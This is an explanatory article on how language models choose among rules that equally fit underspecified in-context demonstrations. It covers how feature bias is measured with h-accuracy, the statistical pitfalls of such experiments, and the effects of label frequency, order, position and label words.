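# Inductive biases of in-context learning: which pattern a language model takes from its demonstrations

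## Why a few examples never settle the task

In-context learning is a language model's ability to adapt to a task from material in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set by training). In the best-known form, the prompt contains demonstrations, which are worked examples that each pair an input with its label or output. The prompt then ends with a query, a new input for the model to answer. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example in which the prompt pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends with "goodbye" and an arrow. A model that continues with "au revoir" has picked up the task, although nothing in the prompt mentions French or translation.

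Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced the term in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3. They contrasted the method with fine-tuning, in which a developer updates the model's weights on thousands of labelled examples. GPT-3 received only as many demonstrations as fitted into its context window of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), typically 10 to 100. In a footnote, they left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from its training.

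Lampinen and colleagues count instructions, explanations and role play as in-context learning, along with demonstrations. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) observe in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* that most prompts today describe a task rather than demonstrate it. Demonstrations are still easier to study because a researcher can control exactly which rules fit them.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, built prompts that two rules fit equally well. In their opening example the positive reviews are all about films and carry the label 1, while the negative reviews are all about restaurants and carry the label 0. A shortened version, with invented reviews, looks like this:

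```
Input: A gripping film with a superb lead.        Label: 1
Input: The soup was cold and the waiter rude.     Label: 0
Input: The best pasta I have eaten in years.      Label:
```

The label words, which stand for the classes, are "1" and "0" here, so they give no hint of what the classes are. Sentiment and topic are both features, or properties of the text that could decide the label, and each predicts it perfectly in the demonstrations. The pasta review gets a 1 if sentiment decides the label and a 0 if topic does. Demonstrations that leave such a choice open are underspecified, and the pasta review is a disambiguating example because the two rules give different answers on it. GPT-3 strongly favoured sentiment.

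### Counting the rules that fit

The problem does not require carefully chosen reviews. Suppose that reviews differ only in sentiment and topic, giving four kinds of input. Each kind can be labelled 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible labellings. The demonstrations fix the labels of two kinds and leave the other two open, so 2² = 4 labellings are consistent with the demonstrations.

| Rule | Positive film | Negative restaurant | Negative film | Positive restaurant |
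|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the review is positive | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if the review is about a film | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 only if it is both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if it is either | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

More demonstrations of the same two kinds do not rule out any of the four rules. Si and colleagues put sixteen in each prompt, eight per label, and all four rules still fit. A majority vote among the rules does not help either, because two of them label a positive restaurant review 1 and two label it 0. The same tie occurs with any number of possible inputs. If there are N of them and the demonstrations label m different ones, 2^(N−m) labellings fit, and exactly half of those give a 1 to any particular unseen input. A third binary feature, such as length, would raise the number of inputs to eight and the number of labellings to 256, of which 64 would fit two labelled inputs. Real reviews differ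 in far more than three ways. The demonstrations would leave a single rule only if they labelled every possible input, which would leave no unseen inputs to predict.

Examples can also fit more than one task outside classification. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) uses the prompt "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?". Tokyo and Paris are each their country's capital and its largest city, so Washington and New York are equally good continuations. Replacing the pairs with Australia → Sydney and Turkey → Istanbul rules out capitals. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) gives examples from translation: "menu: menu" fits both English-to-French translation and plain copying, and "university: 大学" is correct in both Japanese and Chinese.

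Tong and colleagues also measured how ambiguous demonstrations affect accuracy. They gave two Qwen models, with 235 and 30 billion parameters, either ambiguous demonstrations or ones that better identified the intended rule, and kept the test questions the same. One task was to name the sport that the benchmark assigned to a country. With ambiguous demonstrations, the larger model scored 27% after two examples and 20% after eight. With identifying ones, its score rose from 42% to 60%. A second task paired companies with people such as their founders. On this task, the smaller model improved from 74% to 82% even with ambiguous examples, while the larger one got worse with more examples of either kind. Accuracy was higher with identifying demonstrations in every comparison, and going from two ambiguous examples to eight usually helped little or not at all. However, the two sets of demonstrations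 contained different countries and companies, so ambiguity may not explain the whole gap.

### Inductive bias and feature bias

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when the data fit both. In a 1995 survey, Gordon and Desjardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. A learner needs bias in this sense, because without any it would have no grounds for labelling the pasta review.

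Si and colleagues study a narrower kind of bias called feature bias, the tendency to use one feature rather than another that predicts the labels in the demonstrations equally well. They measure it with h-accuracy, which is how often the model's answers agree with each feature on examples where the two features predict different labels.

Whether a given bias helps depends on which task the user meant. A user who wants to sort reviews into praise and complaint can give GPT-3 the film and restaurant prompt and get a working classifier, even though none of the sixteen examples is a positive restaurant review. But if the user wants to send film reviews to one editor and restaurant reviews to another, the same classifier misroutes positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews. The user may not notice these errors, because the model is right on every review that resembles the examples.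 Si and colleagues conclude that in-context learning can succeed on such a prompt only if the model's bias happens to match the task or the user can impose a different bias.

### The choice as Bayesian inference

A common way to describe the choice is Bayes' rule, the formula from probability theory for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Each candidate rule starts with a prior, the weight it has before the model has seen any demonstration. After the demonstrations, its weight is proportional to that prior times how well the rule predicts them:

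P(rule | demonstrations) ∝ P(rule) × P(demonstrations | rule)

The model's answer to a query is then an average of the rules' predictions, using these weights. If the demonstrations are independent given the rule, the last factor is a product with one term per demonstration.

For the film and restaurant prompt, the last factor cancels because all four remaining rules predict every label correctly, so only the prior distinguishes them. Suppose the prior gives sentiment a weight of 0.6, topic 0.2, and the "both" and "either" rules 0.1 each. A positive restaurant review then gets the label 1 with probability 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, whether the prompt has two such demonstrations or two hundred. Adding one positive restaurant review with the label 1 eliminates the topic and "both" rules and raises sentiment to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. Eliminating the "either" rule takes a negative film review with the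 label 0. If labels can be wrong, elimination becomes gradual. With an error rate of one in ten, each example on which two rules disagree changes the odds between them by a factor of nine, so two contrary examples reduce an advantage of 81 to 1 to even odds.

The prior may reflect how often a kind of task occurs in the training text, or it may include a penalty on complex rules, as Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues propose in *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025). A written instruction can also act as a prior over tasks, which is how Nguyen and colleagues treat task descriptions.

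The application to language models goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021). Documents usually have a consistent structure. A biography, for example, tends to move from name to nationality to occupation, and a model that predicts text well must infer which sort of document it is in. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property the concept. A prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" is unlike an ordinary document, but the same inference recovers the relation its lines share.

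Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for artificial text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which produce tokens by moving through unobserved states with probabilities set by the concept. If a model has learned this mixture perfectly, its predictions become optimal as the number of demonstrations grows, provided that the true concept is distinguishable, meaning that the evidence in each example outweighs the noise from joining unrelated examples. Underspecified demonstrations don't meet that condition. They also showed that when concepts are hard to tell apart, the error is limited because similar concepts give similar outputs, but this result assumes that the query comes from the same distribution as the demonstrations. The pasta review comes from a part of the input space that the demonstrations don't cover, where two rules that gave the same outputs on every demonstration can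 disagree completely.

The experiments were small, with Transformers (the standard language model architecture) and an older type of network trained on about 10 million tokens from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but stayed flat when the training text contained only one concept. In-context learning also failed on prompts from concepts outside the training mixture. These results support the claim that in-context learning comes from training on many concepts that the model has to tell apart.

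None of this shows that a language model applies Bayes' rule internally. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) stresses that Xie and colleagues' result is not a theorem about arbitrary natural-language prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the inference as amortized, meaning that training produces a reusable procedure whose outputs approximate the Bayesian answer, and the model does not look up an explicit prior when it answers.

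Even as a description of behaviour, the formula holds only roughly. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested one consequence of it, the martingale property. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner's predictions should not change on average as it adds data points sampled from those predictions. The predictions of the language models they tested did drift, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as it should have. Falck and colleagues consider the Bayesian hypothesis falsified.

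In more recent work, how closely models follow Bayes' rule depends on whether they reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared the probabilities that models assign to hypotheses with exact Bayesian ones, in a guessing game about animals and in an invented protein classification task. Models that answered directly generally violated Bayes' rule. Models that reasoned first could match the exact answer, and with code execution they came close even where no exact formula exists. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar difference in a regression task where the prompt stated the prior. Both experiments gave the model its prior, but a user who supplies sixteen film and restaurant reviews has not stated one. In that situation, Bayes' rule is most useful for separating the evidence in the demonstrations from the model's own prior. It also predicts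 that repeating uninformative demonstrations will not change the relative probabilities of the hypotheses.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

A model's inductive biases depend on its training, which usually has two stages. The first produces a base model, trained only to predict text. In the second, developers train the base model further to follow instructions, which produces an instruction-tuned model. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one common recipe for the second stage, which starts with fine-tuning on examples of good responses and continues with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's judgements of the model's answers serve as the reward. Model families such as Llama 3 and Gemma 3 come in both forms.

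Brown and colleagues could already prompt GPT-3, a base model, with "Translate English to French", so the division between the two stages of training is not absolute. But the second stage adds conventions that a base model lacks. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) had to reword its prompts for base models because "I believe the answer is" relies on the convention that "I" means the user and "you" means the model, which models learn in the second stage.

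A base model treats a list of inputs and labels as text to continue. An instruction-tuned model normally receives its prompt inside a chat template, a fixed format that marks who is speaking, and in that format it may treat the list as a conversation. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that such a model answers the last question instead of continuing the pattern. For tasks such as copying or applying a cipher, the experimenters therefore dropped the template and used plain text that began with a request to continue the pattern.

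Instruction tuning is standard, but it does not improve every result. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found that base models did better than instruction-tuned ones on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning without demonstrations. The tuned models matched or beat the base models only when the prompt included worked examples.

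The two forms can also differ in feature bias. Si and colleagues compared the base GPT-3 with an instruction-tuned version. Both preferred sentiment in reviews, but on tasks with pairs of sentences the base model leaned towards shallow features such as shared words, while the tuned one followed the meaning the dataset was intended to capture. Instruction tuning may have exposed the model to similar tasks. The two versions also differed in their pretraining text, so the comparison doesn't show that tuning caused the whole difference.

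## Building a test that separates two rules

The film and restaurant prompt is one instance of a general procedure that Si and colleagues used to measure feature bias in GPT-3.

### The procedure

The experimenter first chooses two feature functions, h1 and h2, that each take a text and return 0 or 1. For h1, Si and colleagues used the label from an existing dataset, such as whether a review is positive. For h2, they used a feature that they could get from the dataset's metadata or compute with a simple program, such as whether the review ends with an exclamation mark, contains the word "food" or is longer than 40 words. They did this for four tasks: sentiment analysis, detecting toxic comments, answering yes/no questions about a passage, and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

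The next step is to draw sixteen demonstrations in random order, eight with both features at 1 and eight with both at 0. The equal split matters because an imbalance can affect the answers on its own. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had a language model judge whether answers to questions about videos were correct. When three of its four demonstrations had the verdict "Yes", the model accepted 86% of the answers, while human annotators accepted 56.5%. With balanced demonstrations, the model accepted about 55%.

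The format and the neutral labels are the same as in the film and restaurant prompt. With sentiment as h1 and final punctuation as h2, a shortened prompt with invented reviews looks like this:

```
Input: The staff were kind and the soup was hot!    Label: 1
Input: We waited an hour for a cold pizza.          Label: 0
Input: A quiet film that stayed with me for days.   Label:
```

The last review is positive but ends with a full stop, so the sentiment rule gives 1 and the punctuation rule gives 0. The model's answer is the label it assigns the higher probability. Si and colleagues also applied calibration, which corrects for a model's general bias toward one label.

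They tested the model on 1,200 disambiguating examples. In half of them h1 was 1 and h2 was 0, and in the other half the values were reversed. They repeated the experiment with three separately drawn sets of demonstrations and averaged the results.

### What h-accuracy measures

If f(x) is the model's answer to a test item x, and there are N disambiguating examples, the h-accuracy for a feature h is

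h-accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(x) = h(x)]

The term in square brackets is 1 when the model's answer equals the feature's value and 0 otherwise. There are only two labels and the features always differ on these items, so every answer matches exactly one feature, and the h1-accuracy and h2-accuracy add up to 1. An h1-accuracy of 0.9 means that the model's answers matched h1 on nine items in ten, and 0.5 means that they matched each feature equally often.

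A score of 0.5 shows no preference between the two features, but it doesn't show what the model was doing instead:

| How the model answers | Positive review, full stop | Negative review, exclamation mark | h1-accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| By sentiment | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| By punctuation | 0 | 1 | 0.0 |
| 1 only if both features are 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 if either feature is 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
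| At random | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | about 0.5 |

Because the test set is balanced, a model that always answers 1 scores 0.5, and so does a model that has learned a rule combining the two features. Reporting the two kinds of item separately rules out some explanations for a score of 0.5, but it can't distinguish "always answer 1" from "answer 1 if either feature is present". For that, the test also needs items on which the features agree. A model that always answers 1 will get a negative review with a full stop wrong, while one that follows the "either" rule will get it right. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) reported errors for all four combinations of features in its experiments on artificial number sequences.

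The score also doesn't measure how much probability the model gives its answer. A model that gave the sentiment label a probability of 0.51 on every item would get an h1-accuracy of 1.0, the same as a model that gave it a probability of 1 every time. Averaging the probabilities would distinguish the two. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using these probabilities wherever a model answers without reasoning first, because this removes the noise from sampling a single answer.

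### Why three sets of demonstrations may not be enough

Suppose an experimenter compares sentiment with final punctuation and gets h1-accuracies of 0.52, 0.60 and 0.68 from three sets of demonstrations. The average of 0.60 looks like a moderate preference for sentiment. (These numbers are invented. GPT-3's actual preference for sentiment was almost total.)

The usual standard error for a proportion, treating the 1,200 test items as independent, is

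√(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,200) ≈ 0.014

This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.57 to 0.63. The average is seven standard errors above 0.5, so the bias seems beyond doubt.

The calculation leaves out the largest source of variation. All the answers from one prompt depend on the same sixteen demonstrations. If those sixteen happen to include several very emotional reviews, they may push the model towards sentiment on every test item at once. The experimenter wants to know what the model does with demonstrations of this kind in general, and there are only three independent observations of that, one for each set. Their standard deviation is 0.08, so

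standard error = 0.08 / √3 ≈ 0.046

95% interval = 0.60 ± 4.30 × 0.046 ≈ 0.40 to 0.80

The multiplier 4.30 comes from the t-distribution with two degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of sets). It is much larger than the usual 1.96 because three numbers give a poor estimate of the spread. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), a study of natural language inference, computes its intervals in the same way from ten random seeds.

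The interval includes both 0.5 (no bias) and values such as 0.75 (a strong preference for sentiment), so the experiment does not show whether the model has a bias.

Miller describes the same problem in ordinary benchmarks, where several questions often concern one passage of text. Scores within these clusters tend to be correlated, so treating the questions as independent makes the result look too precise. On DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, accounting for clusters made the standard error about three times as large. In the example above, the 1,200 answers for each set of demonstrations form a cluster.

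Adding sets of demonstrations would help far more than adding test items, because the scores vary by 0.08 from one set to another and more items would only reduce an error of 0.014. With the same mean and standard deviation, five sets would give an interval of 0.501 to 0.699, which barely excludes 0.5, and ten would give 0.54 to 0.66. Ten is also a common choice in recent work. *Order Matters* (2025) used ten sets and tried each in ten different orders, which separates the effect of the examples from the effect of their order. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used ten for each task and number of demonstrations, with balanced labels where possible.

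Three sets are enough when a preference is nearly total. Scores of 0.96, 0.98 and 1.00, for example, would give a 95% interval starting at 0.93. The smaller differences that Si and colleagues report need more caution, because their error bars show one standard deviation across the three sets, and a 95% interval would extend about two and a half times as far.

Ahmad and colleagues show how misleading it can be to test only one example. They tried five different worked examples, one at a time, in the prompt of a system that answers questions about videos. The best one raised accuracy by 16 percentage points over a prompt with no examples. The average gain over all five was 5.9 points, which was not statistically significant (t = 1.93, p = 0.126). The corresponding 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 14.

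### Checking that the model can use both features

A high h1-accuracy may mean that the model prefers h1, or that it can't use h2 at all. For instance, a model that can't detect lexical overlap (whether all the words of one sentence also appear in another) will never use it instead of meaning. The experimenter therefore needs to test whether the model can use each feature when it alone predicts the label.

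For punctuation, this could be a prompt with eight reviews that end in an exclamation mark, all labelled 1, and eight that end in a full stop, all labelled 0. Each group would contain four positive and four negative reviews, so sentiment would not predict the label. A second prompt would swap the roles of the two features. If the model labels new reviews well in both cases, it can use both features, and its choice in the main test reflects a preference. If it scores about 0.5 on punctuation, it may be unable to use that feature, or its prior may be too strong for sixteen examples to overcome. Asking the model whether a review ends with an exclamation mark would help to separate these two explanations.

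Si and colleagues did not report a check of this kind. They chose large GPT-3 models partly because smaller ones often did no better than chance on tasks such as natural language inference. They had trouble getting the models to use lexical overlap, and suggested this might be because it is harder for the models to recognise than a text's genre. Without the check, we can't tell from their results whether the models were unable to use such features or just didn't prefer them.

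The check comes from an earlier fine-tuning study, *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and also tested the published version, which was trained on about 30 billion. Their experiments paired four linguistic features, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains "the". Before comparing two features, they fine-tuned each model on a control task for each one alone. They excluded any result where the model's Matthews correlation on a control task was below 0.7. Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for chance, and 0.7 corresponds to 85% accuracy in a balanced test with errors spread evenly over the classes.

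Most models passed most of the controls, but nearly all of them still preferred surface features in the ambiguous tasks. Only the version trained on 30 billion words favoured linguistic features with any consistency, and even it often chose surface ones. A model therefore has to be able to detect a feature in order to prefer it, but detecting it is far from sufficient.

Lovering and colleagues looked for a more graded measure to predict the choice. They called it extractability, meaning how easily a model can learn to detect a feature. To measure it, they trained a classifier on successively larger blocks of examples and added up the bits needed to transmit each new block's labels, given what the classifier had learned so far. This total, known as the minimum description length, is small for a feature that the classifier learns quickly.

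They then fine-tuned models on data where an easy but unreliable feature usually accompanied the reliable feature, which determined the label. They varied how many examples showed the unreliable feature on its own, with the label 0. Across twenty pairs of features, models tended to need fewer of these examples to use the reliable feature when it was easier to extract relative to the unreliable one. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. Both models could learn every reliable feature almost perfectly in isolation, so a model can fail to use a feature it is able to learn when an easier one is present.

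These are correlations, and Lovering and colleagues say they did not establish a causal link. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the work to another form of training. Si and colleagues note that the measure is not straightforward to apply to in-context learning. The measure requires training a classifier repeatedly, whereas in-context learning does not change the model's weights.

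### Where the design came from

The idea of training a learner on ambiguous data and testing it on cases that separate the rules comes from a debate about how children learn grammar. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little evidence to explain the rules they learn, so some of the bias toward those rules must be innate. This is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

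A standard example is how English forms questions. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?", which fits both a rule that moves the first "is" to the front and one that moves the "is" of the main clause. "The dog that is barking is hungry" separates them, because the first rule produces the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children settle on the main-clause rule even though they rarely hear sentences that separate the two rules.

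Researchers turned this argument into an experiment on neural networks. *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?* (2023) describes the usual version, in which almost all the training data fit both a rule based on word order and one based on sentence structure, but the two rules give different results on the test sentences. The amount of training data matters if the results are used to draw conclusions about children. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) notes that most language models train on billions of words, while a child hears fewer than 100 million by the age of five. This objection doesn't apply to measuring a model's bias, where the aim is to find out which rule the model prefers, wherever the preference came from.

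This kind of test also has roots in cognitive psychology. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) used a setting called cue conflict. A learner sees objects of one colour and shape with the invented name "dax", and objects of another colour and shape with the name "fep". It then has to name an object that combines the colour of one with the shape of the other. People tend to go by shape. Si and colleagues applied this framework to the prompt instead of the training data. Dasgupta and colleagues also had a condition called partial exposure, which tests whether a learner relies on a minimal rule or on overall similarity.

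Dasgupta and colleagues trained a small neural network on film reviews in which sentiment and the presence of the word "film" predicted the label equally well. On reviews where the two predicted different labels, the network's answers matched sentiment only 19.7% of the time, so it had mostly learned to rely on the word. GPT-3 tended to follow sentiment instead when Si and colleagues set sentiment against individual words.

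The studies use different scales. Dasgupta and colleagues subtract 0.5 from the accuracy, so their measure runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Warstadt and colleagues use the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic feature, which runs from −1 to 1. An h1-accuracy of 0.8 is 0.3 on the first scale and, if the errors are evenly spread, 0.6 on the second.

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, introduced AmbiBench, a related test of how well a learner identifies the task the experimenter has in mind. It has six classification tasks in three pairs, such as whether a sentence has a human subject and whether it mentions an indoor location. Templates generate the sentences, so the two features in a pair can vary independently. In one experiment, the prompt contained two labelled sentences that fitted both tasks and an instruction that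 either named the relevant feature or withheld it. Each model received 720 prompts of each kind. The prompts that name the feature also serve as a capability check, because a model that fails on them may be unable to use the feature.

Tamkin and colleagues also tested people on AmbiBench, with a new participant for every prompt. When the instruction did not name the feature, participants mostly did no better than chance, as expected, but they were right every time when the task was to detect negation. The researchers suggest that people have a bias towards negation that the models lacked. In another experiment, with up to twenty labelled examples, the best model, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, identified the task more accurately than the participants. All the models did much worse than an ideal learner that answers perfectly as soon as the examples rule out all but one task.

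More recent tests apply the same idea to other kinds of pattern. Wen, Wu and colleagues (*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, 2026) used arithmetic problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the count answers 4, and one that does the subtraction answers 8. They tested snapshots of the open model OLMo3-32B from different points in its training. Its accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion, although its results on common benchmarks remained stable. A preference measured on one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

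### Limits of the method

The test compares only the features that the experimenter thought of. A model with a high h1-accuracy may be following a third feature that matches h1 on the test items. If positive reviews more often contain the word "great", a model that relies on that word will seem to use sentiment. Warstadt and Bowman call this a fundamental limitation of the design in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* (2020). An experimenter can add test items that contradict a particular alternative, but can never exclude every alternative. Si and colleagues suggest finding candidate features automatically, for example by grouping similar texts and treating each group as a feature.

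Some features are also hard to vary separately. Film and restaurant reviews differ in vocabulary and probably in length as well as in topic, so a preference for "topic" could be a preference for any of these. An experimenter can replace a review's final exclamation mark with a full stop and leave everything else unchanged, but can't reverse its sentiment as simply without changing many of its words. Lovering and colleagues began with number sequences for this reason. Templates like those of AmbiBench also give full control, but their sentences are much simpler than the text people usually ask a model to classify.

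Si and colleagues test only binary classification. They say their framework extends to more classes, but the score becomes harder to interpret. With three labels, an answer can disagree with both features, so the two h-accuracies no longer have to add up to 1, and a model that guesses at random agrees with each feature a third of the time. For open-ended tasks such as writing a summary, the experimenter would also need a way to decide which rule an output follows.

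## Ruling out effects of order, position and label words

A model can favour one label for reasons unrelated to the query, such as how often or how recently the label appears in the prompt. How much this distorts a measurement of feature bias depends on the test items. When sentiment competes with final punctuation, a model that always answers 1 scores 0.5 on a balanced test. If the test contained only positive reviews that end in a full stop, the same model would score 1.0 and seem to follow sentiment perfectly.

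Label bias can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model's log-odds for the label 1 (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the label 0) are 1 on positive reviews and −1 on negative ones, so the model follows sentiment on every item. If the prompt adds 3 to both values, they become 4 and 2, and the model always answers 1. Its h1-accuracy falls from 1.0 to 0.5, although the log-odds for the two kinds of review still differ by 2.

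### Majority-label and recency bias

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, identified three such biases in GPT-3. The model favoured the label that occurred most often in the demonstrations (majority-label bias), labels near the end of the prompt (recency bias), and words that are frequent in the training text (common-token bias).

The last demonstration can influence a model's answers more than the majority label does. After three positive film reviews and a final negative one, a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters answered "Negative" on nearly 90% of a balanced test set. In a test of factual knowledge with four demonstrations, the model overused the last demonstration's answer by 16.1 percentage points and the first one's by 8.5. GPT-3 also showed common-token bias, choosing the topic "book" eleven times as often as "artist" on a dataset with equal numbers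 of each.

The majority effect is not always symmetrical. Ahmad and colleagues found that their language-model judge accepted far too many answers when three of its four demonstrations had "Yes" verdicts. When three had "No" verdicts instead, it accepted 58% of the answers, close to the human figure. They suggest that the judge was already biased towards "Yes", so the extra "No" verdicts first had to offset that bias. They tested only one set of demonstrations for each imbalance, and the "Yes"-heavy set also had a different mix of question types.

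### Calibration

Zhao and colleagues corrected for these biases by asking the model to classify an input with no content, such as "N/A", after the same demonstrations. An unbiased model would give each label the same probability. If p holds the label probabilities for a real query and p_cf those for the content-free input, the corrected probabilities are

q = softmax(Wp + b), with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0

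This divides each label's probability by the probability that label received for the content-free input. The softmax function turns these ratios back into probabilities without changing their order, so the model's answer is the label with the largest ratio.

After one negative and one positive review, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Suppose that it then gives a real review 58% (an invented figure):

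| Label | Probability for the review | Probability for "N/A" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.58 | 0.618 | 0.94 |
| Negative | 0.42 | 0.382 | 1.10 |

Calibration changes the answer from "Positive" to "Negative". With two labels, the method amounts to raising the threshold for a positive answer from 0.5 to 0.618.

Zhao and colleagues averaged over three content-free inputs: "N/A", a mask marker and an empty string. Calibration raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. With four demonstrations, it raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news by topic from 61.0% to 85.9%. The correction is specific to one set of demonstrations. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that estimating it again for every query can take too much computation if a system picks new demonstrations each time.

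Moving the threshold does not change how the model ranks the reviews, so calibration can reveal a preference that label bias hid but can't create one. However, "N/A" is not neutral for every feature. It has no exclamation mark and is shorter than 40 words, so a model that classifies by punctuation or length should label it 0. Calibration would mistake that answer for label bias and shift the model's predictions towards 1.

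A safer reference for such features is the average log-odds over the disambiguating examples, because exactly half of them would be labelled 1 under either feature. This correction can still mislead if the model answers 1 only when both features are present. Such a model should answer 0 on every disambiguating example, but centring its log-odds would change about half of those answers to 1. The experimenter should therefore report the uncorrected answers as well.

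### The order of the demonstrations

Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 one negative and one positive review, in that order, and it classified 88.5% of test reviews correctly. When they swapped the two, accuracy fell to 51.3%.

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 orders of four examples with balanced labels on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy on film reviews, while others gave about 50%. A good order for one model was often bad for another. The correlation between the scores of the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 was only 0.05. Most of the failing prompts produced very unbalanced answers, which suggests label bias. Calibration raised accuracy but left much of the variation between orders.

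Lu and colleagues also found a way to choose an order without labelled data. The model generates new inputs from the demonstrations, and the experimenter picks the orders that divide these inputs most evenly among the labels. They measure evenness by the entropy −Σ p_v log p_v, where p_v is the share of inputs that receive label v. On film reviews, this method raised the average accuracy of the largest GPT-2 from 66.8% to 81.8%. It suits a test of feature bias because it doesn't favour either feature, whereas choosing the order by accuracy on reviews labelled by sentiment would favour prompts that make the model use sentiment.

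Order still matters in newer models, though usually less. *Order Matters* tested GPT-5 nano and fourteen open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. On average, the standard deviation of accuracy was 2.0 percentage points across orders and 2.3 across sets of examples. About 250 labelled examples were enough to find a good order, but the best orders did not transfer between two mathematics benchmarks. Each benchmark had one intended task. Underspecified demonstrations may be more sensitive to order, because they contain no evidence to outweigh a small bias towards one pattern.

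Adding demonstrations does not reliably remove order effects. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) compared five random orders on two Qwen models with 14 billion parameters. Variation between orders stayed low on tasks without reasoning but grew on reasoning tasks as the prompt included more worked solutions.

### Where the demonstrations stand in the prompt

A chat model's input usually has a system prompt, which holds general instructions, followed by the user's message. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) placed the same block of five demonstrations at the start or end of each part. They tested ten models on eight tasks, including classification, arithmetic and summarising.

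Placing the demonstrations at the start of the prompt gave reported gains of up to 6 points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, average accuracy was 34% without demonstrations, about 69% with them in each of the three positions before the query, and only 45% with them after the query. The differences between the three positions before the query were not statistically significant.

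No position for the demonstrations was best for every model. Small models tended to do best with them in the system prompt, while Llama 3 70B did best with them at the start of the user's message. Individual answers can also change far more than average accuracy. Moving the demonstrations changed up to 45.5% of one small model's answers on news topics. Cobbina and Zhou measured accuracy, so their results don't show whether position affects which feature a model uses. An experimenter can avoid this question by keeping the position fixed when comparing features or models.

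### Label words that win whatever the query

In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) found that the choice of label words can make a model ignore the query. They tested 20 pairs of label words on five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Two were ordinary language models, which generate text from left to right, and three were diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several steps.

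With the labels "circle" and "square", all five models answered "circle" on almost every query, even though the demonstrations contained equal numbers of both. "Strong" and "weak" worked in every model, but the natural words for a task sometimes failed. On film reviews with eight demonstrations, four of the models answered "positive" for 88–91% of the reviews, although only half were positive.

Word frequency does not explain these results well. Where one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, the more common word won in only 7 of 14 cases. The word the model favoured before seeing any demonstrations was a better predictor, matching the winner in 33 of 45 cases. Order could also reverse the result. When Guo and Yuan labelled positive reviews "ancient" and negative ones "modern", three of the five models almost always answered "ancient" if the labels alternated, but all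 five mostly answered "modern" if the labels came in pairs.

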